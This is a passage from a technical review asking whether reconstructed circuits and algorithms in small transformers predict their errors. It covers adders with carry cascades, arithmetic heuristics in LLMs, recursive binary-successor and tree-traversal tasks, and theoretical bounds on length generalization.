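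It is also unclear whether the model gives the same wrong answers as the pseudocode. Quirke and colleagues give 0901 as the wrong answer to 555 + 446, where the correct answer is 1001. The 2023 pseudocode gives 0001. A simpler procedure that checks only the next column and has no step 3 does give 0901. But it would also get 45 + 55 wrong, along with about 17% of all random five-digit sums, which doesn't fit the 2023 description or a failure rate near 1%. Perhaps 0901 is only a loose illustration. If the model did output 0901, the pseudocode correctly predicts that this sum fails but gives a different wrong answer. A list of the model's wrong answers on a few hundred cascades would settle this, and would measure error agreement for the written procedure.

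### Whether the analysis came first

In the introduction to an early version of their paper, Quirke and Barez write that the high-loss case "was predicted by analysis and proved to exist via experimentation". That would make it one of the clearest advance predictions in the field, but the rest of the paper makes the claim hard to confirm.

Quirke and Barez knew before they had the final model that cascades deserved special attention. Long cascades are so rare in random sums that they changed the data generator to produce more of them and speed up training. The paper also reports the loss for different kinds of sum, including the high loss on cascades, before it describes what the heads do. That may not be the order in which they did the work, but nothing in the paper shows that they found the circuit first.

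The "analysis" may have been of addition itself. Before examining the model, Quirke and Barez listed the subtasks that any correct adder must perform. They identified passing a carry through columns that sum to nine as the most complex, and noted that it has to proceed from right to left. Someone who knew only this, and that the model writes its answer from left to right, could have guessed that these cascades would be hard. As with the rule for inverting matrices, a forecast based on the difficulty of the input is weak evidence about the circuit. The circuit adds the exact limit, which is that the model can pass a carry through one such column but not through two, although the loss plots had already separated those two cases.

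The final losses are also hard to explain. Plots made during training show high and erratic loss when a carry has to pass through nines. Yet in the final table this category has the lowest loss, below 0.001, compared with 0.021 for sums that need no carries. Quirke and Barez warn that these figures are not very informative, because the categories differ so much in frequency. The losses for individual digits are harder to dismiss. The tens digit has by far the highest, at 0.046, followed by the hundreds digit at 0.008 and the thousands digit at 0.003. But the pseudocode never gets the tens or hundreds digit wrong, because it covers every column that can affect them. If missed cascades caused most of the loss, the thousands digit should have a higher loss than either. Something missing from the pseudocode must be contributing to the loss on the tens digit.

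The strongest evidence is in the limitations section of a later version of the paper, where Quirke and Barez report that the model has difficulty with nine-digit sums that come to one billion, such as 999,999,999 + 1, and call for further investigation into why. The pseudocode already explains this. In 999,999,999 + 1, the units sum to ten and the other eight columns each sum to nine, so this is the longest possible cascade. Following the steps gives 999,999,000, in which the last three digits are right and every digit further left misses its carry. If Quirke and Barez had derived the failure from the procedure, they would presumably have recognised this sum as an example of it.

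The best support for the forecast comes from a second model. Quirke and Barez trained another one-layer adder with a different random seed, a different optimiser (the method for adjusting the weights) and a plus sign at the start of each answer. Like the first model, it could pass a carry through one nine but not through a cascade. They had already written down the procedure and identified the failure, so the new results could have contradicted both. This still doesn't separate the circuit's contribution from the architecture's, since a person who had only seen the first model's errors would have made the same forecast.

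### The right sums but the wrong rate

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, connected a model's errors more directly to a gap in its circuit. They trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer to add numbers from 100 to 999. The answers had no leading zeros, so the model also had to work out each answer's length. It answered 98.01% of the test sums correctly.

To find out what an activation encodes, Huang and colleagues train a second network to generate inputs that produce almost the same activation in the model. They then look for what those inputs have in common. If all the generated sums have a 6 and an 8 in the hundreds column while their other digits vary freely, the activation encodes the hundreds digits and little else. This method doesn't use the model's errors, so the description isn't fitted to them.

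At the equals sign, where the model prepares its first answer digit, three heads in the first layer bring in the hundreds digits. The fourth brings in the tens digits, which usually determine whether there is a carry into the hundreds. Huang and colleagues found no consistent path for the units digits. The model usually doesn't need them for the first digit, but it does when the tens digits sum to nine. For example, 362 + 435 is 797 and 362 + 439 is 801, so the units digits determine whether the first digit should be 7 or 8.

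Huang and colleagues found that the tens digits added up to nine in every sum the model got wrong. Only a tenth of sums meet this condition.

The model still answered 80.06% of the sums in this class correctly. The class makes up a tenth of all sums, so its failures come to 1.99% of the total, which is the model's entire error rate. A model with no information about the units would have to guess the carry. Huang and colleagues put chance accuracy at 50%, though a model that always assumed no carry could reach about 55%, since the units produce a carry only 45% of the time. Someone who took the circuit literally would therefore have expected an overall error rate of 4.5% to 5%, more than twice the real one.

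The model must have had some information about the units. Memorisation does not explain its accuracy on these sums, because accuracy was almost the same on training sums of this kind, at 80.45%. Huang and colleagues found faint traces of the units digits in two second-layer heads on some inputs, but left such paths out of their circuit diagram because they were not consistently present. That is reasonable in a summary of how the model usually works, but the omission matters for predicting errors, because those occasional paths seem to have prevented more than half of the expected mistakes on the hard sums.

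Huang and colleagues did not design their causal tests to catch this. To check the circuit for the first answer digit, they patched in activations from sums with different hundreds digits or different tens digits. The results strongly supported the paths in the diagram. To test for a missing path, they would have had to change the units digits in sums whose tens digits add up to nine. Predicting a failure depends on knowing that some information does not reach the output, and tests of the paths in the diagram provide little evidence of that.

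The model's activations also suggest that it treats these sums differently. The heads usually represent the two digits of a column separately, even though only their total matters. Huang and colleagues found clear exceptions only in columns that sum to nine, where 7 + 2 and 6 + 3 can produce nearly the same activation. They suggest that the model encodes these pairs alike because the pairs need special handling. If so, the model had learned part of the missing step.

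The direction of the errors would have provided a further test. If a model can't detect the units, it should sometimes add a carry that isn't there and write 8 as the first digit of 362 + 435. It should go wrong only when there is a carry to pass on if it just has trouble with cascades. The single accuracy figure for the class combines sums with and without a carry to pass on, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

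Huang and colleagues describe the common pattern as one they found by examining the errors, not one they had predicted. Still, the circuit gave a reason to expect errors only in that class, and none occurred outside it.

### Models that add correctly

After finding the flaw in the one-layer adder, Quirke and colleagues tried to train models without it. They later studied 46 models that add, subtract or do both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. For the five-digit adder, putting more cascades in the training data made the one-layer model learn faster but didn't reduce its loss. Using four or five heads didn't help, nor did changing the question format to give the model extra steps before its first answer digit. Two layers with two heads each weren't enough either. The smallest model that worked had two layers with three heads each. This fits the idea that the one-layer model lacked the machinery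 to handle cascades, not just enough examples of them.

The new models sort each column into one of three types: a definite carry (ten or more), a possible carry (exactly nine) or no carry (eight or less). They then resolve the possible carries from right to left:

carry out of a column = yes, if the column is a definite carry, or if it is a possible carry and the column to its right carries

In 445 + 555, the units are a definite carry and the tens and hundreds are possible carries. The carry from the units makes the tens carry, which makes the hundreds carry, so the thousands digit is 1. The model completes this chain before it writes the first digit. When Quirke and colleagues wrote the algorithm as a computer program, it added a million pairs of numbers without an error. They found the same algorithm in all fifteen two-layer addition models. When they found chains of carries that a model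 still got wrong, they corrected those errors through training.

This algorithm gets every sum right, so it can't predict which sums a model will get wrong. Nine of the fifteen models made no errors in a million sums, five made between 1 and 10, and the fourteen-digit model made 199. The fifteen-digit model made only 10, although its task is harder. Since all the models share the algorithm, it cannot explain why one makes about twenty times as many errors as another. The difference must come from how precisely each model carries out the steps, which the description of the algorithm leaves out.

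Errors also didn't help in choosing between algorithms. Quirke and colleagues considered two others for the five-digit model. One extended the old procedure with longer and longer rules for cascades, and the other stored the full total of each column, from 0 to 18. Both add correctly, so the model's correct answers fitted all three algorithms. Quirke and colleagues rejected the first because the model seemed to have too few working parts to finish the calculation in time for the first digit, and the second because it had no role for some parts the model used. The evidence for three types of column came from the activations, where the outputs of several heads fell into three groups. Predicting failures can't replace this kind of internal evidence when a model has almost no failures.

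Subtraction results were less uniform. Two six-digit subtraction models had the same design and amount of training but different random seeds. One failed on 2 questions per million and the other on 3,889. A forecast based on the task or the architecture would have been the same for both, so predicting the difference would require a description of each trained model.

For the models that both add and subtract, a forecast of errors based only on the identified parts of the circuit could easily have been wrong. Quirke and colleagues kept the parts on their map of the circuit and disrupted everything else. The remaining parts were enough for addition, but the six- and eight-digit models lost accuracy on subtraction. The map had missed some redundant heads in the last layer that help deliver borrows (the counterpart of carries), and restoring a small group of them recovered the accuracy. Unlike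 the circuit in the name task, which lacked parts that cause the model's errors, this one lacked parts that prevent them, so someone who tested it alone would have predicted failures that the full model doesn't have.

One of the six-digit models also uses a crude shortcut. After seeing only the first digit of a subtraction, it already treats the answer as probably positive if that digit is 8 or 9. Quirke and colleagues note that this is sometimes wrong and works against a very low loss. By a simple calculation, about 2% of random subtractions start with an 8 or 9 but have a negative answer, as in 812,345 − 934,567. Failing on all of these would mean 20,000 errors per million subtractions, but none of the three-layer six-digit models that could both add and subtract failed on more than four per million. Later steps evidently correct the first guess, so a flawed component leads to wrong answers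 only if nothing else in the model makes up for it.

### Rules of thumb in language models

General language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their arithmetic circuits look quite different. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3. They used short questions, such as 226 − 68, covering the four basic operations. These models represent a number such as 226 as one token, so they don't receive its digits separately.

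In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. They found and evaluated it using only questions that the model answered correctly, so this score doesn't show whether the circuit explains the model's errors. For each operation, about 200 neurons (single units of an MLP) in each of the 16 later layers account for most of the MLPs' contribution to the answer. Most of these neurons follow a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, many neurons each make 158 slightly more likely, and no single neuron calculates the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and their automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to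 a heuristic.

The description did broadly predict which questions the model would do worse on when the researchers damaged it. For each heuristic, they switched off all its neurons and compared 100 questions to which it applies with 100 to which it doesn't. On the relevant questions, average accuracy fell by 29 points from 95%, more than it fell on the others. In another experiment, they used the two numbers and the correct answer to decide which heuristics should matter for each question. Switching off neurons from those heuristics did much more harm than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated ones. In both experiments, though, the researchers had caused the errors by switching off neurons.

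To explain the intact model's errors, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions it answered correctly with 50 it got wrong. They considered whether too few heuristics apply to the failed questions, or whether the heuristics do apply but their neurons respond too weakly or do too little to favour the correct answer.

On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the failed questions than to the successful ones, so the idea that the model fails because too few heuristics apply was wrong. That idea would have been the more useful one, because anyone with a list of the heuristics could have counted how many apply to a given question and predicted failure where the count was low. The data gave some support to the idea of weak responses, since the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower on the failed questions. This is unsurprising, because these neurons produce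 the model's correct answers. It also can't be used to forecast failures, because measuring the contribution requires running the model on the question and knowing the correct answer. The difference between the group averages was small, so it would be a poor guide to any single question.

This therefore explains errors only after the fact and doesn't identify a class of numbers that the model will get wrong. A bag of heuristics may not have an easily described class of failures. The one-layer adder applies a single rule to every column, so a flaw in that rule affects a recognisable set of sums. If hundreds of overlapping heuristics each contribute a little, an error depends on how strongly all of them respond to the two numbers being added. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that split numbers into single digits may work differently.

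For language models, *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes a rule that does identify such a class. It reports that all the models it studied rely on a one-digit lookahead heuristic, regardless of their size or how they split numbers into tokens, and that this limits their ability to add several numbers at once. A model using this heuristic writes its answer from left to right and estimates each carry from the next digit position alone.

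Adding several numbers should be harder than adding two, because the carry into each column can take more values. With two numbers, the incoming carry is at most 1, so a column's own carry is uncertain only when its digits sum to 9, which happens 10% of the time. With three numbers, the incoming carry can be as high as 2, and the column's carry is uncertain when its sum ends in 8 or 9, which happens 20% of the time. With four numbers, the figure is 30%. As with the three-digit adder, this predicts where errors are likely but not how often they occur, since that also depends on how the model guesses in the uncertain columns. Earlier studies had already found that language models struggle to add many numbers, so finding more errors on such sums would be weak evidence for the heuristic. A better test would be whether the errors occur in the columns where one digit of lookahead leaves the carry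 uncertain.

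## Have reconstructed algorithms for recursive tasks predicted errors?

Adding one to a binary number that ends in 0 changes that 0 to 1. If the number ends in one or more ones, they become zeros and the nearest 0 to their left becomes 1, so 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve). Programmers often write this as a recursive function, which calls itself on a smaller part of the problem. In 2023, Shizhuo Dylan Zhang and colleagues used the task to test whether small transformers learn the recursion or a shortcut that usually gives the same answer. They concluded that the models learn a shortcut, and that knowing it let the researchers "correctly predict" 91% of failures, though the significance of that figure depends on what was counted.

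### Writing numbers with three symbols

The study writes numbers with the symbols 01, X0 and X1. The symbol 01 stands for the number one, and every number contains it exactly once, as its leading digit. X0 doubles the number it precedes, and X1 doubles it and adds one. Eleven is X1 X1 X0 01, which works out from the right as 1, 2, 5, 11. Three rules define the successor, the number plus one:

1. The successor of 01 is X0 01.
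2. The successor of X0 b is X1 b, where b is any number.
3. The successor of X1 b is X0 followed by the successor of b.

Only the third rule calls the function again. For eleven (1011 in binary), it applies twice, once for each 1 at the end, and then the second rule completes the answer. The recursion depth is the number of times the third rule applies. The first rule applies only to numbers made up entirely of ones, which are also the only numbers whose successor has an extra digit.

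Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on two digit orders. The reverse order puts the last binary digit first, as above, so a model can process each digit as it comes. The natural order puts the leading digit first, so eleven is 01 X0 X1 X1. A model that writes its answer in this order has to compute where the final run of ones starts before it gets there, just as an adder that writes from left to right has to compute its carries in advance.

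Each model had a two-layer encoder, which processes the whole input, and a two-layer decoder, which writes the answer one symbol at a time. The training data were all the numbers from 1 up to a limit of at most 131,072. Half of these end in 0 and need no recursion, and only 17 consist entirely of ones. The researchers put random amounts of padding before each input so that the models would practice on positions beyond the length of their training numbers.

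### From attention plots to an algorithm

In the natural-order model, what the researchers call the recursion head is the head in the decoder's last layer that focuses on the point where the zeros begin. In the reverse-order model, the recursion head attends to any X1 that the model has already written. The first X1 marks the boundary after which the output is a straight copy of the input.

Tampering with the partly written answer showed that the natural-order model relies mainly on position. When the researchers moved the position encoding of the bit before the run to a random place, the model wrote an X1 at the next step and then X0s, as if the run started there. When they gave an earlier symbol the position encoding from just before the end of the answer, the model stopped immediately. From these results, they reconstructed the natural-order algorithm:

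1. Use the input to work out where the answer ends and how much of the front part to copy.
2. Copy that part.
3. Write a single X1.
4. Write X0s up to the end position.

The reverse-order model finds where the first X1 belongs, writes X0s up to there, writes the X1 and copies the rest. The researchers thought it starts copying once it finds an X1 in its own output. To check, they replaced one of the early X0s with an X1, which should make the model start copying too soon. In about 93% of cases it did, and copied the remaining symbols perfectly. In the rest, it began writing X1s but went wrong after a few symbols. The researchers thus usually predicted the particular wrong output correctly, although they had caused the error themselves.

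They also looked for signs of genuine recursion by training linear classifiers on the models' activations. For the main natural-order model, one classifier predicted whether an input needed recursion with 66% test accuracy, and another predicted the recursion depth with 14%. This fits a model that works by position and doesn't track depth, but linear classifiers can miss information stored nonlinearly.

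None of these experiments removed the recursion head, so its role in the algorithm is still a guess based on attention plots. The plots may be useful even if the guess is wrong, because Li and colleagues found that attention patterns in their bracket models could reveal which rule a model would follow when the model did not use those patterns in a straightforward way.

### Following the steps on 1011 and 1111

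In natural order, 1011 is 01 X0 X1 X1. The model copies only the 01, because the next digit is the 0 that the carry will change. It then writes X1 and fills the two remaining places with X0s, which gives the correct answer, 01 X1 X0 X0, or 1100. The same steps work for every number that contains a zero. For 1010, for example, the model copies the first three digits and then writes X1, which gives 1011.

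The number 1111 is written 01 X1 X1 X1. It has no 0 for the carry to change, so there is no prefix to copy. The steps always write an X1 before the X0s, but the correct answer, 10000, is 01 followed by four X0s and contains no X1. Anyone who has the steps can therefore see, without running the model, that they fail on 1111 and every other number made entirely of ones.

It is harder to say what the wrong answer should be. The written steps leave some doubt about whether the answer ends where the input does or where the correct answer would. The table works out both possibilities:

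| | Symbols written for 1111 | Binary number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 01 X0 X0 X0 X0 | 10000 |
| Steps, ending where the input ends | X1 X0 X0 X0 | not a valid number |
| Steps, ending where the correct answer ends | X1 X0 X0 X0 X0 | not a valid number |
| Model's typical wrong answer | 01 X0 X0 X0 | 1000 |

Neither version gives the model's typical answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model looks for the position just before the run, as usual, but for these numbers that position is in the padding. The model then has to choose between X1 and 01 for its first symbol. It chooses 01, which makes it stop one symbol too early. They report this "from observation", so they did not derive the exact wrong answer from the algorithm alone.

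A slightly different description of the model would have been enough to derive the error. Only all-ones numbers get longer when one is added, so a model that always makes its answer as long as its input will get the length right for every other number. If it has also learned that every number starts with 01, it should answer 1111 with 01 X0 X0 X0. But Zhang and colleagues describe the model as computing the number of bits "required", which is five for this input, so their description, taken literally, implies an answer of the right length.

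### What the 91% counts

The natural-order model failed on all-ones numbers 100% of the time. This is an impressive but narrow test of the algorithm, because there is only one such number of each length. There are 24 among all numbers of 18 to 41 bits, the range the same group used in a later experiment. A random test would almost certainly miss them, since only one of the 131,072 numbers with 18 bits is all ones.

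Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that they can predict 91% of failure cases. In the body of the paper, 91% is the share of failures in which the model wrote one X0 too few. The figure therefore describes what the model writes when it fails, not which inputs it fails on. A reader of the abstract alone would probably assume that 91% of the inputs the model got wrong were in the class that the algorithm picks out.

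The two figures would be the same if every all-ones number led to an answer one symbol short and no other input did. Zhang and colleagues don't break the failures down this way. The remaining 9% could be all-ones numbers with some other wrong answer, or they could be other inputs, where the algorithm gives no reason to expect a failure. They also don't report how many failures the percentage is based on.

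The reverse-order algorithm has the same gap. On 1111 there is no place for the first X1, so the model would never start the copying that supplies the final 01. The algorithm therefore implies failure on the same inputs as the natural-order algorithm. Zhang and colleagues report that both kinds of model tend to fail at the greatest recursion depths, but they give the 100% figure only for the natural order. A later version of the study, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), adds that the failures are especially consistent in the natural order. The two algorithms, as written, do not explain this difference.

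The later version also describes a second type of edge case: numbers that start with 10 and have only ones after that, such as 1011. The natural-order steps handle 1011 correctly. If the model has trouble with long numbers of this form, as the later version suggests, the written algorithm did not predict it. The researchers write that they identified both types from earlier experiments.

### Whether the prediction came first

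The researchers softened their claim between the two versions. In a 2023 section heading, they called most of the failures "foreseeable" from the reconstructed algorithm. In the corresponding 2024 heading, they wrote that the algorithms "explain" how the models fail, and they removed the 91% figure from the abstract.

The later version says the researchers had "noticed" the failures, which doesn't establish the order of events. They probably saw the failures early, because they plotted accuracy separately for each recursion depth, and these plots would have shown a collapse at the maximum depth even to someone who knew nothing about the algorithm. Neither version states whether they made the plots before or after the tampering experiments.

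The later version argues that nobody could identify the edge cases beforehand without understanding the learned algorithm. This seems too strong for the all-ones numbers. They are the only inputs that use the first of the three rules, they are very rare in training, and their answers have an extra digit, so a careful tester would probably try them without looking inside the model. But the tester would not know in advance whether the model had learned to handle them anyway. Researchers can tell this from the algorithm, and this is what it adds to the forecast, if they worked it out before they saw the results.

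Repeating the edge cases in the training data later reduced these failures, substantially improving accuracy on them in both orders with little effect on other inputs. Giving the edge cases more weight in each training update, without repeating them, made the model worse on ordinary inputs. Training the one-layer adder on extra carry cascades had not lowered its loss, which suggested a limit in the architecture. The recursive model, by contrast, can learn much of the missing case from a different mix of examples with the same architecture, so a forecast based on its original algorithm may be wrong after retraining.

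### How the learning rate changes the algorithm

The learning rate controls how much training changes the weights at each step. Zhang and colleagues used a standard schedule, in which the rate rises and then falls, and multiplied it by a constant, C. In the natural-order models, the recursion head appeared when C was close to 1 but not when C was small. Models trained with a low learning rate also followed the reconstructed algorithm less reliably on longer numbers when the researchers moved the position encodings.

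When the researchers trained natural-order models only on numbers with shallow recursion, test accuracy fell more steeply at the low learning rate than at the higher one. Training accuracy did not show this difference, since the model with the low learning rate still fitted its training data almost perfectly. For reverse-order models, the same restriction had no severe effect at either learning rate.

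In 2023, the researchers thought the models might be learning different algorithms. In the later version, they instead describe the learning rate as affecting how precisely a model carries out its algorithm. If the algorithms differ, researchers have to analyse each model from scratch to forecast its errors. If only the precision differs, the models should still fail on the all-ones numbers, but a less precise model will also make errors that the written steps don't predict. The tampering results fit either account.

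The 91% figure comes only from models with C = 1. The forecast that 1111 will produce 1000 therefore applies to transformers that add one to binary numbers only if they were trained in the natural order, at that learning rate and without repeated edge cases.

### Tree traversals

The study's second task was to list the contents of a binary tree, in which each node holds a character and has up to two branches below it. A preorder traversal lists a node, then its left branch, then its right. An inorder traversal lists the left branch, then the node, then the right branch. For a tree with *a* at the top, *c* on the left and *t* on the right, preorder gives *act* and inorder gives *cat*.

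The models could do full preorder traversals of trees they had not seen in training, but they failed completely at inorder traversals. The input already lists the nodes in preorder, along with brackets and markers for empty branches. A model can produce the right answer by copying the nodes and skipping the brackets and markers, and the attention plots suggest that it does this. This rule works for trees of any depth, so it doesn't predict any errors.

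Zhang and colleagues suggest that inorder traversal has no such shortcut, because a model would need something like a stack, a memory that keeps track of unfinished branches. This reasonably explains the failure, but it doesn't help separate the trees the model gets wrong from those it gets right, since the model failed completely.

The researchers also trained models to carry out only one, two or three steps of a traversal. They used activation patching to find the most important attention heads, then examined what those heads attended to. For two steps of an inorder traversal, the model can copy the left branch and then return to the start of the bracketed sequence for the top node. For three steps, it must also distinguish the top node from other nodes that have branches. Important heads then attended to bracketed sections the model had already written, which did not happen with two steps.

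Depth-specific tricks like these could let researchers predict both where a model will make an error and which wrong symbol it will write. For example, if a model used the two-step trick on a problem that needed three steps, it should write the top node's character where another node's belongs. Zhang and colleagues report no test of this kind.

The later version predicts only that accuracy will fall as trees get deeper. It also reports that adding heads helps, which fits the researchers' view that different heads handle brackets at different depths. But deeper trees are harder under almost any account of the model, and larger models often do better, so neither result is much evidence about this particular algorithm. A more specific prediction would have been difficult because the patching experiments did not reveal the full circuit and there was no complete procedure to follow by hand.

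## Can the length at which a model breaks be predicted?

The written steps for adding one to a binary number fail on numbers of any length made entirely of ones. Most length failures are harder to predict from the written algorithm, which often contains nothing about length. A model that adds ten-digit numbers correctly may fail at eleven digits or at a hundred.

### Why a circuit says little about longer inputs

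Transformers can fail on inputs longer than those in training even when training has adjusted every position encoding, so untrained encodings can't be the only cause. Zhou and colleagues packed several examples into each training window and shifted them at random, so that every encoding was trained. Their models still did no better than chance at addition and parity (whether a string has an even or odd number of ones) on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training. Examples of at most 20 tokens never require an attention head to link two positions 40 apart, so they do little to determine how strongly it will link them in a longer input.

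Attention also thins out. Suppose a head scores the right token higher than each of the others by an amount a. With n tokens in the input, the right token receives this share of the head's attention:

share = eᵃ / (eᵃ + n − 1)

If the matching digit's attention score is 5 higher than every other token's, it receives 89% of the attention with 20 tokens, 43% with 200 and 13% with 1,000. The written step "look at the matching digit" is the same at all three lengths, but later layers receive a much weaker signal from that digit as the input grows.

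Finally, researchers usually measure a circuit on short inputs, and patching between inputs of equal length can hide its use of position. They can recover some of the missing information from the weights. For a first-layer head, for example, they can calculate how strongly the encodings of positions 1 and 40 affect the attention score between those positions, without running the model on a long input. None of the studies below used such a calculation to predict the length at which a model breaks.

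### Forecasts from the task alone

Most predictions about length are based on the task rather than the trained model. Zhou and colleagues based theirs on RASP, a programming language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. Their version, RASP-L, has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A RASP-L program may compare two positions or move one step from a position, but it may not halve a position number, because encodings that support halving up to position 20 may not support it at position 50.

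The RASP-L conjecture holds that a fully trained transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can do it.
3. The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails elsewhere.

As expected, models handled inputs longer than those they were trained on in four tasks with short programs. Models that had learned to count sequences of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect at 100. Models trained to copy up to 40 distinct symbols could copy 50, and those trained to sort 35 or more items did well at 50. On finding the most frequent symbol, even models trained on strings of at most 10 symbols reached a median accuracy of 50% on strings of 60. Models failed on three tasks without simple programs (addition, parity and copying strings with repeated symbols).

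Earlier studies had reported the failures on addition and parity, so the conjecture explains those after the fact. The tasks that Zhou and colleagues redesigned are better evidence for it. They labelled the digits of each number so that digits in the same place shared a letter, and had the model write the units first, which allows a short program. They then tested 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chain. Most runs became perfect once training included sums of more than 40 digits. With the same labels but the answer in the usual order, which needs a much longer program, no run generalised. The conjecture predicted which format would do better, but the 40-digit figure came from the experiment.

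The forecast therefore covers likely success or failure on a task but doesn't give the length at which a model breaks. It also doesn't describe any particular model, because Zhou and colleagues don't claim that a trained model's weights resemble the program. A researcher who can't find a short program hasn't shown that none exists.

### The Limit Transformer and the problem of copying

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) formalizes much of the conjecture. It defines the Limit Transformer, a hypothetical transformer that handles inputs of any length with one fixed set of rules. The main theorem requires its position encodings to repeat after a fixed number of places. Any other effect of position on attention must depend only on the distance between two tokens and vanish beyond a fixed distance. Under these restrictions, the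 model can attend to the previous token or to every second token, but not to the token halfway back.

The theorem concerns an idealised form of training. For each length n, the procedure finds transformers that are correct on every input up to length n/2 and picks one that is close to the simplest. Simplicity here covers the number of layers and heads, numerical precision, the size of the weights and how much distant positions attend to one another. If a Limit Transformer that meets the two restrictions can do the task, then for every n above some threshold N₀, the chosen transformer is correct all the way up to length n. The proof runs roughly as follows:

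1. The preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many algorithms that the procedure can ever choose.
2. Every wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some finite length.
3. Once the training inputs reach that length, the procedure can no longer choose that algorithm.
4. After the last wrong algorithm has dropped out, only correct ones remain.

N₀ is thus about twice the length at which the wrong algorithm that stays correct longest makes its first error. The proof shows that N₀ exists but doesn't give its value, and Huang and colleagues leave a practical estimate to future work.

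The theory treats copying a string differently depending on whether its symbols repeat. If all the symbols differ, a model that has just written *a* can find *a* in the original and write the symbol after it. In *abaab*, though, *a* is sometimes followed by *b* and sometimes by another *a*. Matching the last few symbols instead of one works only if no sequence of that length repeats. Looking back by exactly the length of the string works for any string, but that distance grows with the string, which the theory's restrictions don't allow.

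Huang and colleagues prove that no other method avoids this. In a Limit Transformer with these restrictions, the second half of an input can use at most C log₂ N bits of information about a first half of N symbols, where C depends on the model. That many bits can distinguish at most N^C strings. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2^N possible first halves. Once N is large enough, 2^N exceeds N^C, and the model must treat some pair of different strings as the same.

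Knowing a model's circuit could turn this general result into a forecast of the length at which the model fails. Suppose researchers found that a model copies by matching the last ten symbols. A random string of 65 *a*'s and *b*'s has about a one-half chance of containing a ten-symbol stretch that occurs twice and is followed by a different symbol each time. Errors should therefore become common at around that length, and only on strings with such a repeat. This example is hypothetical, but it shows the kind of detail that a forecast based only on the task leaves out.

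Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs up to length 50 and tested them at lengths 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic problems and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a simple machine with finite memory can recognise. They classified the languages using C-RASP, a programming language whose programs count the positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the 17 languages and proved that the other four have none. Models generalised to the longer inputs on the 13 but not on the four. One of those four looks easy, since the model must track whether the last symbol other than *e* was a *b*. Standard measures of a language's complexity predicted the results much less well.

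That is a good record for a forecast of success or failure. But Huang and colleagues searched for training settings that worked well at lengths up to 100, so the successes show what a well-chosen model can do, and an arbitrary one may do worse. And the main theorem guarantees success on some tasks but doesn't prove that models must fail on the rest.

### How long the training inputs must be

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, estimated the missing threshold for small models. They compare two Limit Transformers, one standing for the trained model and the other for the correct answer. For any long input, they construct a short one on which each transformer behaves almost as it does on the long one, for example by keeping the proportions of the tokens that receive attention. If the two agree on all short inputs, they must then nearly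 agree on the long one. For one-layer models, a sufficient training length is:

N = O(max{2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε²})

Here p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one. L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the number of places after which position encodings repeat, |Σ| is the number of different tokens, τ is the greatest distance at which relative position matters, and ε is the permitted error. Doubling |Σ| multiplies the second term by 64, and halving ε multiplies it by 4. The O hides a constant factor, so the formula shows how the required length grows but doesn't give a number of digits.

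In the experiments with one- and two-layer models, error rose with input length and then levelled off, and the plateau was lower when the training inputs were longer. The length at which such a model breaks therefore depends on how much error a user counts as broken, and a model whose plateau is below that threshold never breaks.

Later results limit how far this approach can go. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gave guaranteed training lengths, based on the complexity of the correct rule, for C-RASP programs with one layer and some with two. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no algorithm can compute such a length for all two-layer programs. For any equation in whole numbers, they build a program that accepts a string only if the counts of its letters solve the equation. If an algorithm could compute a safe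 length, a computer could test every string up to that length to find out whether the equation has a solution, and it was already known that no algorithm can do this for every equation. Izzo and colleagues' bound for two layers still holds because it covers a narrower class of models and tolerates a small error.

The results are more favorable at fixed precision, which is what real hardware uses. Yang and colleagues show that training inputs whose length is exponential in the size of the program are enough for length generalization, and that much shorter inputs are not enough in the worst case. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) also consider the number of training examples. For models without position encodings, they calculate a length C such that any two models that agree on every string up to length C agree on all strings.

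Both quantities matter, as a comparison of two rules shows. One rule accepts strings with at least ten *a*'s, and the other rejects everything. They give the same answer on every string shorter than ten symbols. On random strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, they give different answers for one in 1,024 strings at length 10, but for 59% at length 20. Consistent with this, Henry and colleagues find that lengthening the training strings can help far more than adding more of them.

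All these bounds give a training length that guarantees success. A model trained only on shorter inputs may still generalise perfectly or may fail at the next length up, so the bounds don't predict the length at which it breaks either.

### Models that differ only by chance

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, tested whether models trained on the same task break at the same length. They trained ten models, each with 25 million parameters, to add numbers of up to 40 digits, using labelled digits and reversed answers. The models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. All ten reached a training loss close to zero and added perfectly at the lengths seen in training. At 100 digits, the best was more than 98% accurate, while others did far worse.

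The order of the training data mattered too. Across 15 combinations of three sets of initial weights and five data orders, accuracy on long sums varied widely even between models with the same initial weights, though some initial weights did well with almost any order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during training, while accuracy on familiar lengths stayed nearly perfect. A forecast based only on the task, the architecture and the set of training examples would be the same for all these models, so it would be wrong for some of them.

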